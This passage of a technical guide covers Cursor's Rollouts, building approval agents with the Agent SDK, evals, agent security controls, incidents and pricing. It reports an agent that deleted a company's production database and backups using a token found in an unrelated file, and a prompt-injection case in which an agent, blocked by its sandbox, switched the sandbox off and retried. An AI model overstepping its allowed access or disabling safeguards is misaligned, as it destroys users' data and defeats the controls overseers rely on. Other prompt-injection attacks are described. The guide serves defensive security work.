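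The lack of flag support is a fairly large gap for teams that use flags heavily. Suppose the shop deploys the discount box on Monday with its flag off. Customers see no difference, and Rollouts correctly finds nothing wrong. On Thursday a product manager turns the flag on and checkout slows down. Nothing triggers Rollouts because there was no new deploy, and the pull request still has Monday's healthy verdict on it.

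The same change may also have had less review, since rules like Vercel's let an agent approve features that are still switched off. Each of these decisions makes sense separately, but together they could let a feature reach every customer without anyone having examined it closely. Until Rollouts supports flags, the team should treat turning one on as a release, with a named person watching the signals from the original plan. A slightly clumsy alternative is to control the flag from a file in the repository, so that turning it on takes a pull request and a deploy, which Rollouts will monitor like any other change.

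### Whether Rollouts works

Cursor's launch material for Rollouts includes no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Lalkaka lists three things that Rollouts "does well today" (finding local regressions, recognising intended effects and pointing out missing instrumentation), but doesn't say how often it succeeds at any of them.

Public benchmarks for diagnosing incidents don't settle it either. In OpenRCA and ITBench, the best known, an agent gets data from a faulty system and has to find the cause. Agents solved only a small minority of the incidents in the first published results, but those results used models from 2024 and early 2025, which are far weaker than today's. Rollouts' task is also easier in one respect, because it starts with a specific change and the time that change went live, while an agent in these benchmarks often has to search a whole system.

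A trial on ordinary work will contain too few regressions to show how reliably the tool catches them. If one change in 25 causes a regression, the 50 or so changes that Cursor's launch credit covered for Teams customers would include about two, and catching both could easily be luck. The false alarm rate is easier to judge, because nearly all the changes are harmless. Most people would probably keep reading the reports after two or three false alarms in 50 changes, but not after twenty.

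The team can measure how often Rollouts catches bad changes by recreating ones that caused trouble in the past, much as Airbnb's researchers did with security flaws. It can put ten of these on separate branches and deploy them to staging one at a time, with enough artificial traffic to produce a clear signal. Adding a delay to the code is a poor substitute because Rollouts reads the diff and would see the delay there. Even if Rollouts catches all ten changes, its true detection rate could be as low as about 72%.

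The team should also compare each plan with what went wrong in the original incident. If the plan leaves out the signal that would have revealed the fault, the team can add it to future plans. If the plan included the signal and Rollouts still missed the regression, the more likely cause is the baseline or the amount of traffic.

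## Building an agent with the Agent SDK

Cursor's ready-made approval agent, PR Routing & Approval, doesn't support GitLab or Bitbucket, and neither does Rollouts. Teams on those platforms would have to build their own approval agent with the Agent SDK, while teams on GitHub have less reason to build one.

### When a ready-made bot will do

A custom agent needs an owner to test it, adjust it when the model changes, and answer colleagues when it gets something wrong. It therefore makes sense to check first whether changing a ready-made bot's settings would be enough.

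PR Routing & Approval accepts a custom prompt, separate policy files for different folders, and connections to outside tools. The policy file closest to the changed code takes priority, and if it isn't clear which of two conflicting rules is more specific, the agent follows the stricter one. By default, the bot's status check passes even when the bot declines to approve a change, so a team that wants the check to fail has to turn on a setting.

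Framer, which makes a website builder, automated pull request approvals with a prompt, without writing its own agent code. *Cursor's Automated PR approval system at Framer* describes how Framer's engineers adapted one of Cursor's Automation templates. At first the agent sometimes approved a pull request, withdrew the approval, then reapproved it. Under the new prompt, the agent had to write one sentence each on whether the change could fail silently, whether anyone would notice, and whether it had subtle effects. A weak answer raised the risk level by one. If the agent couldn't tell whether new behaviour was intended, it also had to find a Slack thread in which someone other than the author had agreed to the approach.

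But a prompt can't guarantee that last rule, because the model might misread the thread and count the author's own thumbs-up. With the Agent SDK, a team could write a short function that compares the approver's name with the author's and refuses the approval if they match. The best reason to build an agent is probably that some rule has to hold every time. Other good reasons are that the ready-made bots don't support the team's code host, or that the agent has to run on the company's own servers.

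Cursor's own example is kb-reviewer. According to Lalkaka, a team at Cursor built it in about a day to check pull requests against the team's large, fast-growing set of notes on lessons from past work. It now runs on every pull request in Cursor's main codebase, flags changes that contradict a lesson, and cites the note behind each finding. The citation is a good idea because some notes will be out of date, and an engineer who spots one can correct the note instead of the code. Lalkaka doesn't say how many of the findings are right. Other teams might take longer than a day, since this team already had its notes and worked at the company that made the framework.

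### Two SDKs with nearly the same name

An SDK, or software development kit, is a package of code for building on another company's product. Cursor has two, and it's easy to open the wrong documentation.

The Cursor SDK, released in April 2026, lets a program create a Cursor coding agent, send it a request and collect the answer. In *Build programmatic agents with the Cursor SDK*, Sadanani says teams were using it to start agents from their build systems and to put agents inside their own products. The shop could use it in a nightly script that asks an agent to summarise the day's failing tests. The SDK has versions for Python and for TypeScript, a form of JavaScript that checks what kind of data each function receives.

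The Agent SDK, released in October, is for building agents that stay deployed and react to events, such as an agent that responds to every new pull request. The SDK handles incoming messages, keeps a record of each conversation, and includes tools for testing and deployment.

The reliable way to tell the two releases apart is by package name, `@cursor/sdk` for April's and `@cursor/agent-sdk` for October's. The name "Agent SDK" can refer to either, since Cursor titled a webinar on the April release "Cursor Agent SDK". A coding agent could easily confuse the two, so it helps to include the exact package name in the prompt.

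Cursor didn't explain in either of its October announcements how the packages fit together. The packages' settings for the model and the working folder have the same form, which suggests that the Agent SDK runs the same coding agent underneath. That would also fit ITmedia's description of an SDK in Grok Build for making custom agents on the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and context.

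### From an empty folder to a working agent

The command `npx @cursor/agent-sdk init ./my-bot` creates a project folder, according to Cursor's *Agent SDK* (2026). A developer can start from a template for a security reviewer, an approval agent that follows code owners' policies, an agent that repairs pull requests, or one that sorts incoming tasks in Linear or Jira. Running `agent-sdk dev` starts the agent on the developer's computer, along with a playground page for sending it test messages.

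The configuration is short. This version, adapted from Lalkaka's example, defines an approval agent for the shop:

```
import { defineAgent } from "@cursor/agent-sdk";

export default defineAgent({
  name: "shop-approver",
  model: {
    id: "composer-2.5",
    params: [{ id: "effort", value: "high" }],
  },
  local: { cwd: "/srv/shop-approver" },
});
```

- The `import` line loads the function `defineAgent` from the package.
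- `export default` hands the finished definition to the SDK.
- `name` is what the team calls the agent.
- `id` selects the model, here Composer 2.5.
- `params` sets options for that model. High effort makes it reason for longer before it acts. The available options differ between models, so anyone who changes the model should check this line too.
- `cwd` stands for "current working directory", the folder the agent works in on that machine.

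The agent's prompt is in a separate Markdown text file, `instructions.md`. For the shop, the prompt would describe which changes count as low risk and ask for the written evidence that Framer's prompt requires.

The `tools` folder holds the actions the agent can take, each written as a TypeScript function in its own file. The shop might have one function that approves a pull request and another that requests a reviewer. Firm rules belong in these functions. If changes to the checkout need human review, for example, the approval function can check the list of changed files and refuse if it includes any checkout code. The agent can still misjudge a change, but it can't approve one that the rule forbids, as long as the team makes sure it has no other way to approve pull requests.

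Three other folders are optional for a simple agent. `skills` contains longer procedures the model loads only when it needs them, which saves room in its context window. `mcp-connections` adds tools from outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. `channels` defines where the agent receives and answers messages. The command `agent-sdk validate` checks the project for mistakes, and `agent-sdk info` lists the parts the SDK has found.

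An agent can wake when someone opens or comments on a pull request, when tests finish, when someone mentions it in Slack, or on a schedule. Other services can wake it with a webhook, an automatic message that one program sends another when something happens. GitHub events arrive through the team's Cursor account, so the agent doesn't need a public web address. Cursor mentions this only for GitHub, so a team on GitLab or Bitbucket will probably need more setup.

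Follow-ups on a pull request or Slack thread continue the same session, and Cursor keeps a record of every message and tool call. When the agent wrongly approves something, the record shows which files it opened beforehand.

For larger jobs, an agent can pass a task to a specialised agent with its own tools and sessions, or divide it among subagents that work in parallel. The shop's approver could send every database schema change to an agent set up with the migration rules. One agent should still make the final decision, because agents in a team tend to leave problems for each other to handle.

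### Evals and replayed pull requests

An eval is a repeatable test of an agent's behaviour. In the Agent SDK, it sends the agent a fixed message and checks which tools the agent used, what input it gave them, and the form of its reply. One eval for the shop might use a pull request that corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation, and pass if the agent approves it once. Another might use a one-line change to a discount rule, and pass only if the agent requests a reviewer and never calls the approval function.

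Checking an agent's actions works better than checking its wording, because a model rarely phrases a reply the same way twice. But an agent can pass this kind of check for a bad reason. For example, it might refuse the discount change because the description was short, then approve the same change with a longer description. Adding a second version of each important case, with a different description, would reveal this.

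Developers can run `agent-sdk eval` on their own computers or in continuous integration. Running it in continuous integration matters more over time because it tests changes before they are merged. For example, a colleague who softens one sentence in `instructions.md` finds out before the merge whether the agent has started to approve changes to payments.

The launch post's one customer testimonial is also about evals. Michael Gyarmathy, a principal engineer, says built-in evals let his organisation try new ideas quickly and reliably, and that the SDK allowed it to build every part of its "software factory" on Cursor's servers. The testimonial is marketing and includes no figures or description of what the agents do. Lalkaka names the customer as the PGA Tour but lists Gyarmathy under PGA America. The PGA Tour and the PGA of America are separate golf organisations, so it isn't clear which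 one he meant.

The command `agent-sdk github replay` lets developers test an agent on a real pull request instead of writing realistic test cases by hand, which is slow. Given the pull request's address, the command recreates the messages that GitHub would send about it and delivers them to the agent. With two more options, it also saves those messages for use in evals. Cursor describes no equivalent for GitLab or Bitbucket.

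Before replaying anything, the team should replace the approval function with one that only writes the verdict to a file. Otherwise the agent may post comments and approvals on real pull requests.

### What 150 correct approvals prove

The shop replays all 400 of its old pull requests with known outcomes, including eight that it later had to revert or repair. The agent approves 150 of them, but none of those eight.

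An agent that is wrong in 2% of its approvals would still get through 150 of them without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.98^150), so at 95% confidence the test can't rule out an error rate of about 2%. If the agent approved 100 pull requests a day, that rate would mean two bad approvals a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the test is too small to show it.

| Approvals without a mistake | Highest error rate still plausible | Bad approvals at 100 a day |
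|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | Two a day |
| 600 | 0.5% | One every two days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every ten days |

Framer's engineers watched the automatic approvals closely for a month and found none that a person would have firmly rejected. In one repository, the agent approved 155 pull requests in 30 days. By the same arithmetic, if those approvals were the only evidence, the error rate could still be just under 2%.

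Few teams have 3,000 suitable pull requests, but bad ones are more informative than good ones. The replay contained only eight bad ones, and an agent that approves nearly a third of bad changes has about a 5% chance of declining all eight. The shop could add changes that reviewers sent back for a serious fault, and recreate others from past incidents, until it has 60 bad changes. If the agent declines all 60, it probably approves at most 5% of such changes.

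That gives a much better estimate. In the replay, 2% of the pull requests were bad and the agent approved three in eight, so 100 approvals a day would mean about 270 pull requests, about five of them bad. If the agent approves at most 5% of the bad ones, it makes a bad approval about once every four days at worst. This estimate holds only if future bad changes resemble the 60 past ones and the shop noticed every bad change in its history.

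### Why past cases may mislead

An old pull request can show the agent whether the change should have been approved. A replay resends the original event, but the agent will probably look up the pull request as it is now, with the reviewers' objections and perhaps a link to the revert. The current code may also contain the later fix. To avoid this, the shop can make a private copy of the repository, go back to the version before the change, and open the pull request again without the comments. It should use the author's first version, since an approval agent has to judge uncorrected changes and the merged version may include corrections that reviewers asked for.

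The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If 90 of the 150 approvals came from one migration, those 90 are nearly identical, and the evidence is closer to 60 approvals. Tuning the prompt on the same pull requests used to test the agent causes a similar problem, because the instructions gradually fit those examples. The team should set aside a third of the cases and use them only for the final test.

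One run per case isn't enough either, as the inconsistent approvals at Framer show. If the agent approves a particular bad change one time in five, a single replay will miss the problem 80% of the time. But the agent may run again on every push, and over five pushes it would approve that change at least once about two-thirds of the time. Running each bad case ten times would catch most such changes and takes little work compared with finding new cases.

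People also change their habits once an agent can approve their work. One engineer at Framer began asking his coding agent to put refactored code in a separate pull request, because the approval agent would accept it and colleagues would have less to read. This is sensible, but the approval agent now reviews more refactors than the old cases contained, and a refactor can remove a permission check without anyone noticing.

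Finally, the model can change while the project's code stays the same. When Cursor retired Composer 2, it redirected SDK requests for that model to Composer 2.5 so that existing scripts would keep working. After such a switch, an approval agent might still run but make slightly different decisions. Running the evals every week, as well as after each edit, would detect a large shift in those decisions.

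A trial on new pull requests avoids several of these problems. cubic, a rival review tool, has a shadow mode that lets teams test automatic approval before it submits real approvals on GitHub. A team can do the same with the Agent SDK by keeping the function that only records verdicts. People still review everything, and their decisions show which of the agent's approvals would have been wrong. At 100 approvals a day, the shop would have 3,000 in six working weeks. Reviewers shouldn't see the agent's verdict until they have given their own, because it may influence them.

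The team should also test early whether the agent can approve pull requests at all. In *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user on Cursor's forum reported that an approval Automation couldn't approve pull requests opened by other Cursor Automations, the ones the user most wanted to automate. GitHub doesn't let an account approve its own pull requests. The user considered registering a separate GitHub app for approvals, and a team that builds its own approver may need one too.

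### Running it on Cursor's servers or your own

The command `agent-sdk deploy` builds the agent, gives it a web address and starts it on Cursor's servers. The team can then use the same logs, evals and playground that are available on a developer's computer, and manage passwords and connections from Cursor's dashboard.

An agent can also run on the team's own servers as a single process in Node, the standard program for running JavaScript outside a browser. The team can package it in a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The team then has to restart the agent after a crash, keep its session records safe and install updates. If an approval agent crashes, the main effect is that pull requests wait for a person, so a small team could accept an occasional crash.

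Running the process locally probably doesn't keep the code entirely in-house. With the earlier Cursor SDK, local agents read files on the customer's machine but still send every model request to models that Cursor hosts. The Agent SDK's configuration also selects a model from Cursor's list. A company whose rules forbid sending code to outside services should get a clear answer from Cursor before building anything.

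### Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI offer similar frameworks, with equally confusing names.

| Company | The company runs the agent | The customer runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Agent SDK, deployed to Cursor | Agent SDK, as a Node process |
| Anthropic | Claude Managed Agents | Agent SDK |
| OpenAI | Agents API | Agents SDK |

Cursor's customers can move a project between the two columns. Anthropic and OpenAI have a separate product for each, so a team should decide who will run the agent before it writes much code. Anthropic recommends Managed Agents for customer-facing chat products, and its Agent SDK for internal tools, batch jobs and regulated companies that must own their infrastructure. An approval agent would fit the second group.

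Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* describes the package as Claude Code in library form, for Python and TypeScript. According to Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK*, each running agent is a long-lived process with its own shell, folder and session files, so a team can't treat it like a web service that keeps nothing between requests. OpenAI's Agents SDK is for teams that run the agent on their own server. It includes handoffs between specialised agents, checks that can pause a run for human approval before a risky step, and traces for debugging. OpenAI's *Agents API* instead runs cloud agents on a managed version of the software behind Codex, its coding agent.

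Cursor's main advantage is its choice of models. Cloudflare's *Agent setup*, a comparison of coding agents, lists Claude Code and Codex as limited to their makers' models and Cursor as able to use models from several providers. The comparison applies fairly directly to Anthropic's Agent SDK and OpenAI's Agents API, which build on those two agents, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's Agents SDK. A Cursor customer can change models by editing one line and rerunning the evals. The customer still depends on Cursor to keep each model available, and it remains uncertain whether OpenAI's models will be.

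Leaving any of these frameworks takes some work. Prompts and skills should move easily, because they are mostly plain text and every coding agent in Cloudflare's comparison supports skills and the Model Context Protocol. The configuration, channels and evals are specific to Cursor. A team can limit how much it must rewrite by keeping its approval rules in ordinary functions that the tools call, and its test cases in a plain file that lists each pull request with the correct verdict. That file is worth more than the agent's code, because the team can use it to test any replacement.

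## Limiting what the agents can reach

Evals and trial runs make an agent's mistakes rarer but can't rule them out, so a team also has to limit the damage one mistake can do. That damage depends mostly on what the agent can reach.

### What the tools ask for

A Cloud Agent needs permission to read and change the repository it works on and any repositories it depends on. Teams often give the agent passwords for testing, and Cursor lets them connect it to databases and other outside services. Rollouts extends this access to the deployment system and the telemetry provider.

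| Access | If an agent makes a mistake | If an outsider misleads it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to the code | It pushes a faulty change | It plants a security flaw or copies private code elsewhere |
| Slack | It posts in the wrong channel | It passes on private messages |
| Deployment system | It stops a healthy release | It lets a harmful release continue |
| Telemetry | It blames the wrong change | It reveals customer details from the logs |
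| Passwords and keys | It alters or deletes live data | It hands the keys to an attacker |

Passwords and keys are the most dangerous things an agent can reach because they give it all of their owner's access, not just what the task needs. One session can hold many of them. NVD's *CVE-2026-61613 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let a malicious web page run code inside a Cloud Agent's session and reach its files, credentials and GitHub access tokens. Cursor fixed it on 31 March 2026.

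### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and that material in the same form and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

Cursor's agents read plenty of text that outsiders can write. A Slack channel may include guests from a partner company. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open a pull request on a public repository and write anything in its description. Logs can also contain outsiders' text. If an online shop logs every rejected discount code, anyone can type a sentence into the discount box, and an agent investigating the log later may read it.

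Some of the products' most useful features make it harder to limit what the agents can reach. A subscription can wake a coordinator when nobody is watching, and Cloud Agents run terminal commands without asking for approval. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* warns that an attacker could exploit this to make an agent upload private code to another site. A coordinator might also save an injected instruction in shared context, where every later agent would read it.

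Researchers keep finding ways around the defences. *Cursor AI Code Editor Fixed Flaw Allowing Attackers to Run Commands* (The Hacker News, 2025) describes how a message in a public Slack channel could make Cursor's agent run an attacker's commands on the computer of someone who had only asked for a summary. Cursor fixed that flaw in July 2025. In September 2026, the firm Forever Security reported that a web page could hide a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asked for approval, which took one press of Enter. When Cursor's sandbox, which restricts what commands can do, blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack didn't always work, and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*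 (2026).

Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* tells administrators to treat written rules as suggestions, and it describes the classifier that screens an agent's riskier actions as "best-effort". It recommends combining both with approvals, sandboxes and hooks (scripts that run at fixed points and can block a command). It calls these three controls deterministic, but the Forever test suggests that a sandbox is deterministic only if the agent can't turn it off.

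Cursor's security guides don't include figures for how often any of these layers stops an attack. Even a very high rate would leave a risk, because attackers can keep trying. If a defence stopped 99% of attempts and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 87% (1 − 0.99^200). It is safer to assume that an attack will eventually succeed and to limit what the affected agent can do.

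### The controls, in the order to set them up

Cursor offers some version of every control below, but it reserves much of what an administrator can enforce for Enterprise customers.

| Control | What Cursor provides | Parts that need an Enterprise plan |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Service accounts | All of it |
| Least privilege | Choice of repositories, protected secrets | None listed |
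| Short-lived credentials | Temporary tokens for cloud services | None listed |
| Network limits | Lists of permitted sites | A lock that users can't override |
| Human approval | Draft pull requests, hooks | Hooks for the whole team |
| Self-hosted machines | Agents on the team's own hardware | Private links to a company's own code host |
| Logs | A dashboard of agent runs | Streaming and export to other systems |

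The first step is to stop running shared agents under one person's name. According to Cursor's *Security overview*, a Cloud Agent can reach only what the person who started it can reach, so an agent started by the most senior engineer may have the widest access. A service account belongs to the team, so its agents keep working when an employee leaves, and administrators can replace its keys in one place. Cursor's *Service Accounts* says these accounts cost nothing extra and don't use up a seat. Notion, whose workspace app can run Cursor's agents, recommends them for team-owned agents because the account's GitHub authorization controls which repositories those agents can use. A team on a cheaper plan could get part of the benefit by paying for one more seat and linking it to a GitHub account that can open only the shop's repository.

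Next, the team should give each account only the access its job requires, a principle called least privilege. Administrators choose which repositories Cursor can open, and they can block sensitive ones. The team should limit keys in the same way. An agent that tests the discount box needs only a database of invented customers, and a read-only telemetry key should be enough for Rollouts.

An agent can see the value of a key stored as an ordinary environment variable. If the team marks the key as a Runtime Secret, Cursor strips the value from transcripts, tool results and commits, but commands can still use the key, so an agent can still misuse it. With Anthropic's network secrets, a proxy adds the key to a request after the request leaves the agent's machine. The agent has no key to leak, but it could still ask the service to do something harmful.

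For cloud services, Cursor recommends short-lived tokens over stored keys. The agent's machine creates a signed token that proves its identity, using a standard called OpenID Connect, and a service such as AWS accepts this in place of a permanent key. Thefts in autumn 2026 show why this helps. The security firm Wiz traced two keys that attackers had stolen through a hosting platform. In both cases someone tested the key within 30 minutes but waited days before using it heavily, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). A token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then. Starting on the fourth day, one key was used for about 800,000 calls to Amazon's AI service over 30 hours. After a week, the other was used for about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. Wiz put the combined usage at over $100,000.

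A Cloud Agent can reach the whole internet by default. By contrast, OpenAI's Codex has no internet access after setup unless the customer turns it on, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Cursor's customers can restrict agents to a standard list of sites plus their own additions, or to their own list alone. Cursor's services and code hosts stay reachable even then, so a list blocks most destinations but not all. The entries should be exact. For example, to let agents upload screenshots, a team should permit Cursor's own storage address rather than the whole Amazon region, where an attacker could also rent space. A developer's personal setting can override the team's default unless an Enterprise administrator locks the policy.

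Human review is only a partial safeguard. Cursor says agents open draft pull requests and nothing merges until a person has reviewed them, but teams can hand that review to an approval agent, and a pull request doesn't cover what an agent does directly from its terminal. The system that carries out irreversible actions, such as deleting data or refunding customers, should therefore require approval for them. For instance, a database host might require a second person to confirm a deletion. Hooks can add another barrier. Cloud Agents run the hooks stored in a repository, except during early read-only exploration. Those hooks are ordinary files, so a person should review any change to them.

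Self-hosted machines come late in this order because they solve a narrow problem. Cursor's *Governed Cloud Agents for private code and internal services* steers companies towards machines that Cursor manages, with a private connection to the company's internal systems, and suggests self-hosting for unusual hardware, network or policy requirements. Cursor keeps the managed agents' virtual machines in an Amazon account separate from its other production systems. A self-hosted machine may sit inside the company's network, where a misled agent can reach more, and the company's team has to isolate, patch and reset the machine.

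Logs show what an agent did and which keys to replace, though they don't prevent anything. Enterprise customers can send records to their own logging system, with one identifier for a Project's coordinator and all the agents under it, according to Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export*. The export omits the content of the agents' commands and results unless an administrator turns it on. Cursor can't supply earlier records later, so the team should decide whether to turn it on before anything goes wrong. Cursor removes secrets from this content by matching known patterns, which will miss some, so a log that includes it needs the same protection as the secrets.

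### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. In 2026 a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. Most of what is known about the case comes from the founder, Jer Crane.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into credentials that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, and found a token that would let it do so in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to Railway's whole API, including the ability to delete volumes. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane said on X that Railway had not warned him of this. Railway's system deleted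 the volume without asking for confirmation. Railway also kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too.

According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the newest backup PocketOS could restore at first was three months old, and its customers were missing every booking made since. Crane later confirmed that the company had recovered the data.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what led to the action. But it fits Crane's statement that PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, which didn't prevent the deletion.

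The shop should assume that an agent can use every key it can read. It should search its repositories and the agents' machines for forgotten tokens and check what each one can do, regardless of why the team created it. It should keep backups in a separate account that no agent's key can access.

Several of the controls above would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. A service account for the agent wouldn't have limited a token that PocketOS had made for something else. The deletion didn't go through a pull request, so a reviewer had no chance to catch it there. A network allowlist would probably have included Railway, since the agent's task involved services there. A token that lasted fifteen minutes would still have allowed the deletion, which took nine seconds, although the one in the old file would have expired long before then.

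### Mindgard's report and Cursor's reply

Some attacks don't need an agent. In December 2025, the security firm Mindgard told Cursor that its Windows editor would run a program called git.exe in a project's main folder as soon as the user opened that folder. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes the seven months that followed. Cursor took a month to answer because an automation had failed. HackerOne, which handles Cursor's bug reports, closed the report as out of scope, then reopened it after reproducing the flaw. Cursor then left several requests for updates unanswered, and Mindgard published the details on 14 July 2026.

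Cursor responded the next day with *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). It argued that customers choose which repositories, tools and outside content to bring in, so flaws that depend on malicious material already being present generally fall outside its reward programme. It called the preconditions narrow and pointed to Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. It also admitted it should have replied to Mindgard sooner. In *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Mindgard objected that Workspace Trust is off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for.

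Mindgard has the better argument on the main point, because users can't take responsibility for a program that starts without asking them, even if a company can decide what it pays rewards for. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. In August, Cursor announced that it had changed the code, and it advised users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

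This case shows that teams should treat a stranger's repository as a program and open it in a disposable virtual machine. They should also install updates promptly, without waiting for a security advisory. In July, Cursor fixed a similar flaw in its command-line agent three days after Manifold Security reported it, but published no advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*.

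Neither defences against prompt injection nor human approval of an agent's actions would have prevented the git.exe problem. Short-lived credentials would at least have left less for an attacker to find on the computer.

### The key that Fireworks exposed

Cursor's most serious incident of the autumn began at Fireworks AI, a supplier that trains and runs AI models for other companies. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that held records of agents' coding sessions. Cursor disclosed the incident on 29 October and explained it on 13 November in *An update on our recent security incident*.

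An attacker obtained the key and copied the records. The records were mostly from 2025 and came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, the setting that stops Cursor from training on a customer's code. A few still contained credentials, which let the attacker into some of the business tools Cursor uses. Those tools held archived source code, support emails, contact details, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that customers had sent to support staff.

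On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace, where they stayed for about 11 hours. The extension collected details about each computer and tried to set up remote access. Cursor said a key step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines, according to Business Standard's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* adds that programming errors probably kept it from working on many Windows and Mac computers. Cursor last detected the attacker on 1 November and blocked that attempt.

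At most 5,000 users received the false extension. Cursor says that the session records exposed fewer than 0.05% of users and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. Cursor gave no totals, but Mindgard put Cursor's active users at more than 7 million in July, and 0.05% of 7 million is 3,500 people.

Cursor says the attacker did not reach its production systems, the Cursor app or its updates, customers' code repositories, or the Cloud Agents that customer teams use. It says prompts and code from Privacy Mode were also safe. Outside forensic experts helped with the investigation, but these findings come from Cursor itself.

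Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks, in a statement on 9 November, traced its breach to a cloud company that hosted its research and development machines. Fireworks said the attackers had entered its own development systems on 24 October. Uber had to notify nearly 150,000 drivers that the attackers had taken their personal data. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats* reports that Notion, which also lost customer data, cut its ties with Fireworks on 3 November. Fireworks had already found a separate intrusion on 6 October.

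Wiz counted at least 14 affected developer platforms by early November but found no proof that one group had attacked them all. Attackers also broke into Railway, PocketOS's host, that October. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) reports that they decrypted stored customer settings, which often include passwords, from up to 1.85% of Railway's workspaces, or about 100,000.

Cursor keeps Cloud Agent conversations indefinitely by default, so anything a customer types into an agent may remain stored for years after the session ends. Teams should require Privacy Mode where their plan allows it, keep passwords out of chats and support tickets, and replace keys on a schedule. Because most of the stolen records were from 2025, a key that its owner replaced every three months would almost certainly have stopped working by October 2026.

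Network limits and human approval wouldn't have protected customers here, because the attacker never went through a customer's agents. Self-hosted machines probably wouldn't have helped either, since the conversations still pass through Cursor.

The attacker behind the false extension altered copies in the marketplace's cache. Verifying extension signatures, an option in Cursor's hardening guide, is probably a better defence against altered copies than delaying updates. The guide also lists a setting that delays each new extension version for a chosen number of hours. A one-day delay would outlast an 11-hour attack, but it might have let the false versions through if the genuine ones had already been public for a day. A list of approved publishers wouldn't have helped, because the extension appeared under Anthropic's name.

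Anyone who installed the fake version should also replace every key on that computer. In April, the security firm LayerX showed that any extension could read the API keys and session tokens Cursor stored on it, and Cursor hadn't fixed this by the end of the month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026).

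## Working out the cost and the gain

An engineer has to set up a Project, secure it and review its output, and model usage costs extra. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the agents cost and how much more useful work the team finishes.

### Plans and included usage

Cursor now sells its tools to new customers as part of the X Subscription, which also covers the Grok chatbot and the social network X. The table uses the plans listed in Cursor's *Models & Pricing*.

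| Plan | Price per month | Weekly usage of Cursor's own models | Cloud Agents and Bugbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | No |
| Plus | $8 | Base amount | No |
| Premium | $30 | 4 times Plus | Yes |
| Super | $100 | 15 times Plus | Yes |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 times Plus | Yes |

Projects rely on Cloud Agents, so they probably require at least the Premium plan. Teams pay the Premium, Super or Ultra price for each member and can mix the three. Each Enterprise customer negotiates a price, and its members share one pool of usage.

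The only models the included usage covers are Composer 2.5 and three versions of Grok. The Grok apps share the same usage, so someone who generates a lot of images has less left for coding agents that week. Cursor doesn't state the base amount in tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) or dollars, so it is hard to tell in advance how many Projects a plan will support. The best way to find out is to run one typical job and see how much the remaining usage falls.

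Customers pay for other companies' models from the first request, at the maker's list price, using prepaid credit. Teams and Enterprise customers pay Cursor another $0.25 per million tokens for most of these models. Customers can set a monthly cap on this extra spending. But each team shares one cap and one balance, so one badly configured Project could use up everyone's credit.

The price list doesn't mention Security Reviewer or Rollouts. Cursor set its launch credit for Rollouts as a number of changes, which suggests it charges by use. A team should get a price before turning on either bot for every pull request.

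Customers on older plans can keep them, and some would be better off doing so. According to a reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on Cursor's forum, those plans include $20, $70 or $400 of usage of other companies' models, plus a separate allowance for Cursor's own. The new plans include no usage of other companies' models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Cursor wird Grok Build*, advises teams to check the costs before they switch.

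### What 21 agents cost

Suppose the shop gives a Project a job that uses one coordinator and 20 subagents. Each subagent works in 50 steps, and the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. If the conversation grows steadily to 120,000 tokens, it averages 60,000, so the model reads about 3 million tokens for each subagent. Most of this is text it has already processed, which providers store in a cache and bill at a lower rate. The subagent writes 40,000 of the 120,000 tokens.

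These amounts are guesses, and real jobs vary a lot. The prices are per million tokens and come from Cursor's list. For Claude models, the price of new input is the cache-write price.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | One subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | $12.50 | $0.25 | $50 | $4.25 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | $3 | $0.50 | $15 | $2.46 |
| Opus 5.5 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 | $2.00 |
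| Grok 4.7 | $2 | $0.50 | $6 | $1.98 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 | $1.00 |
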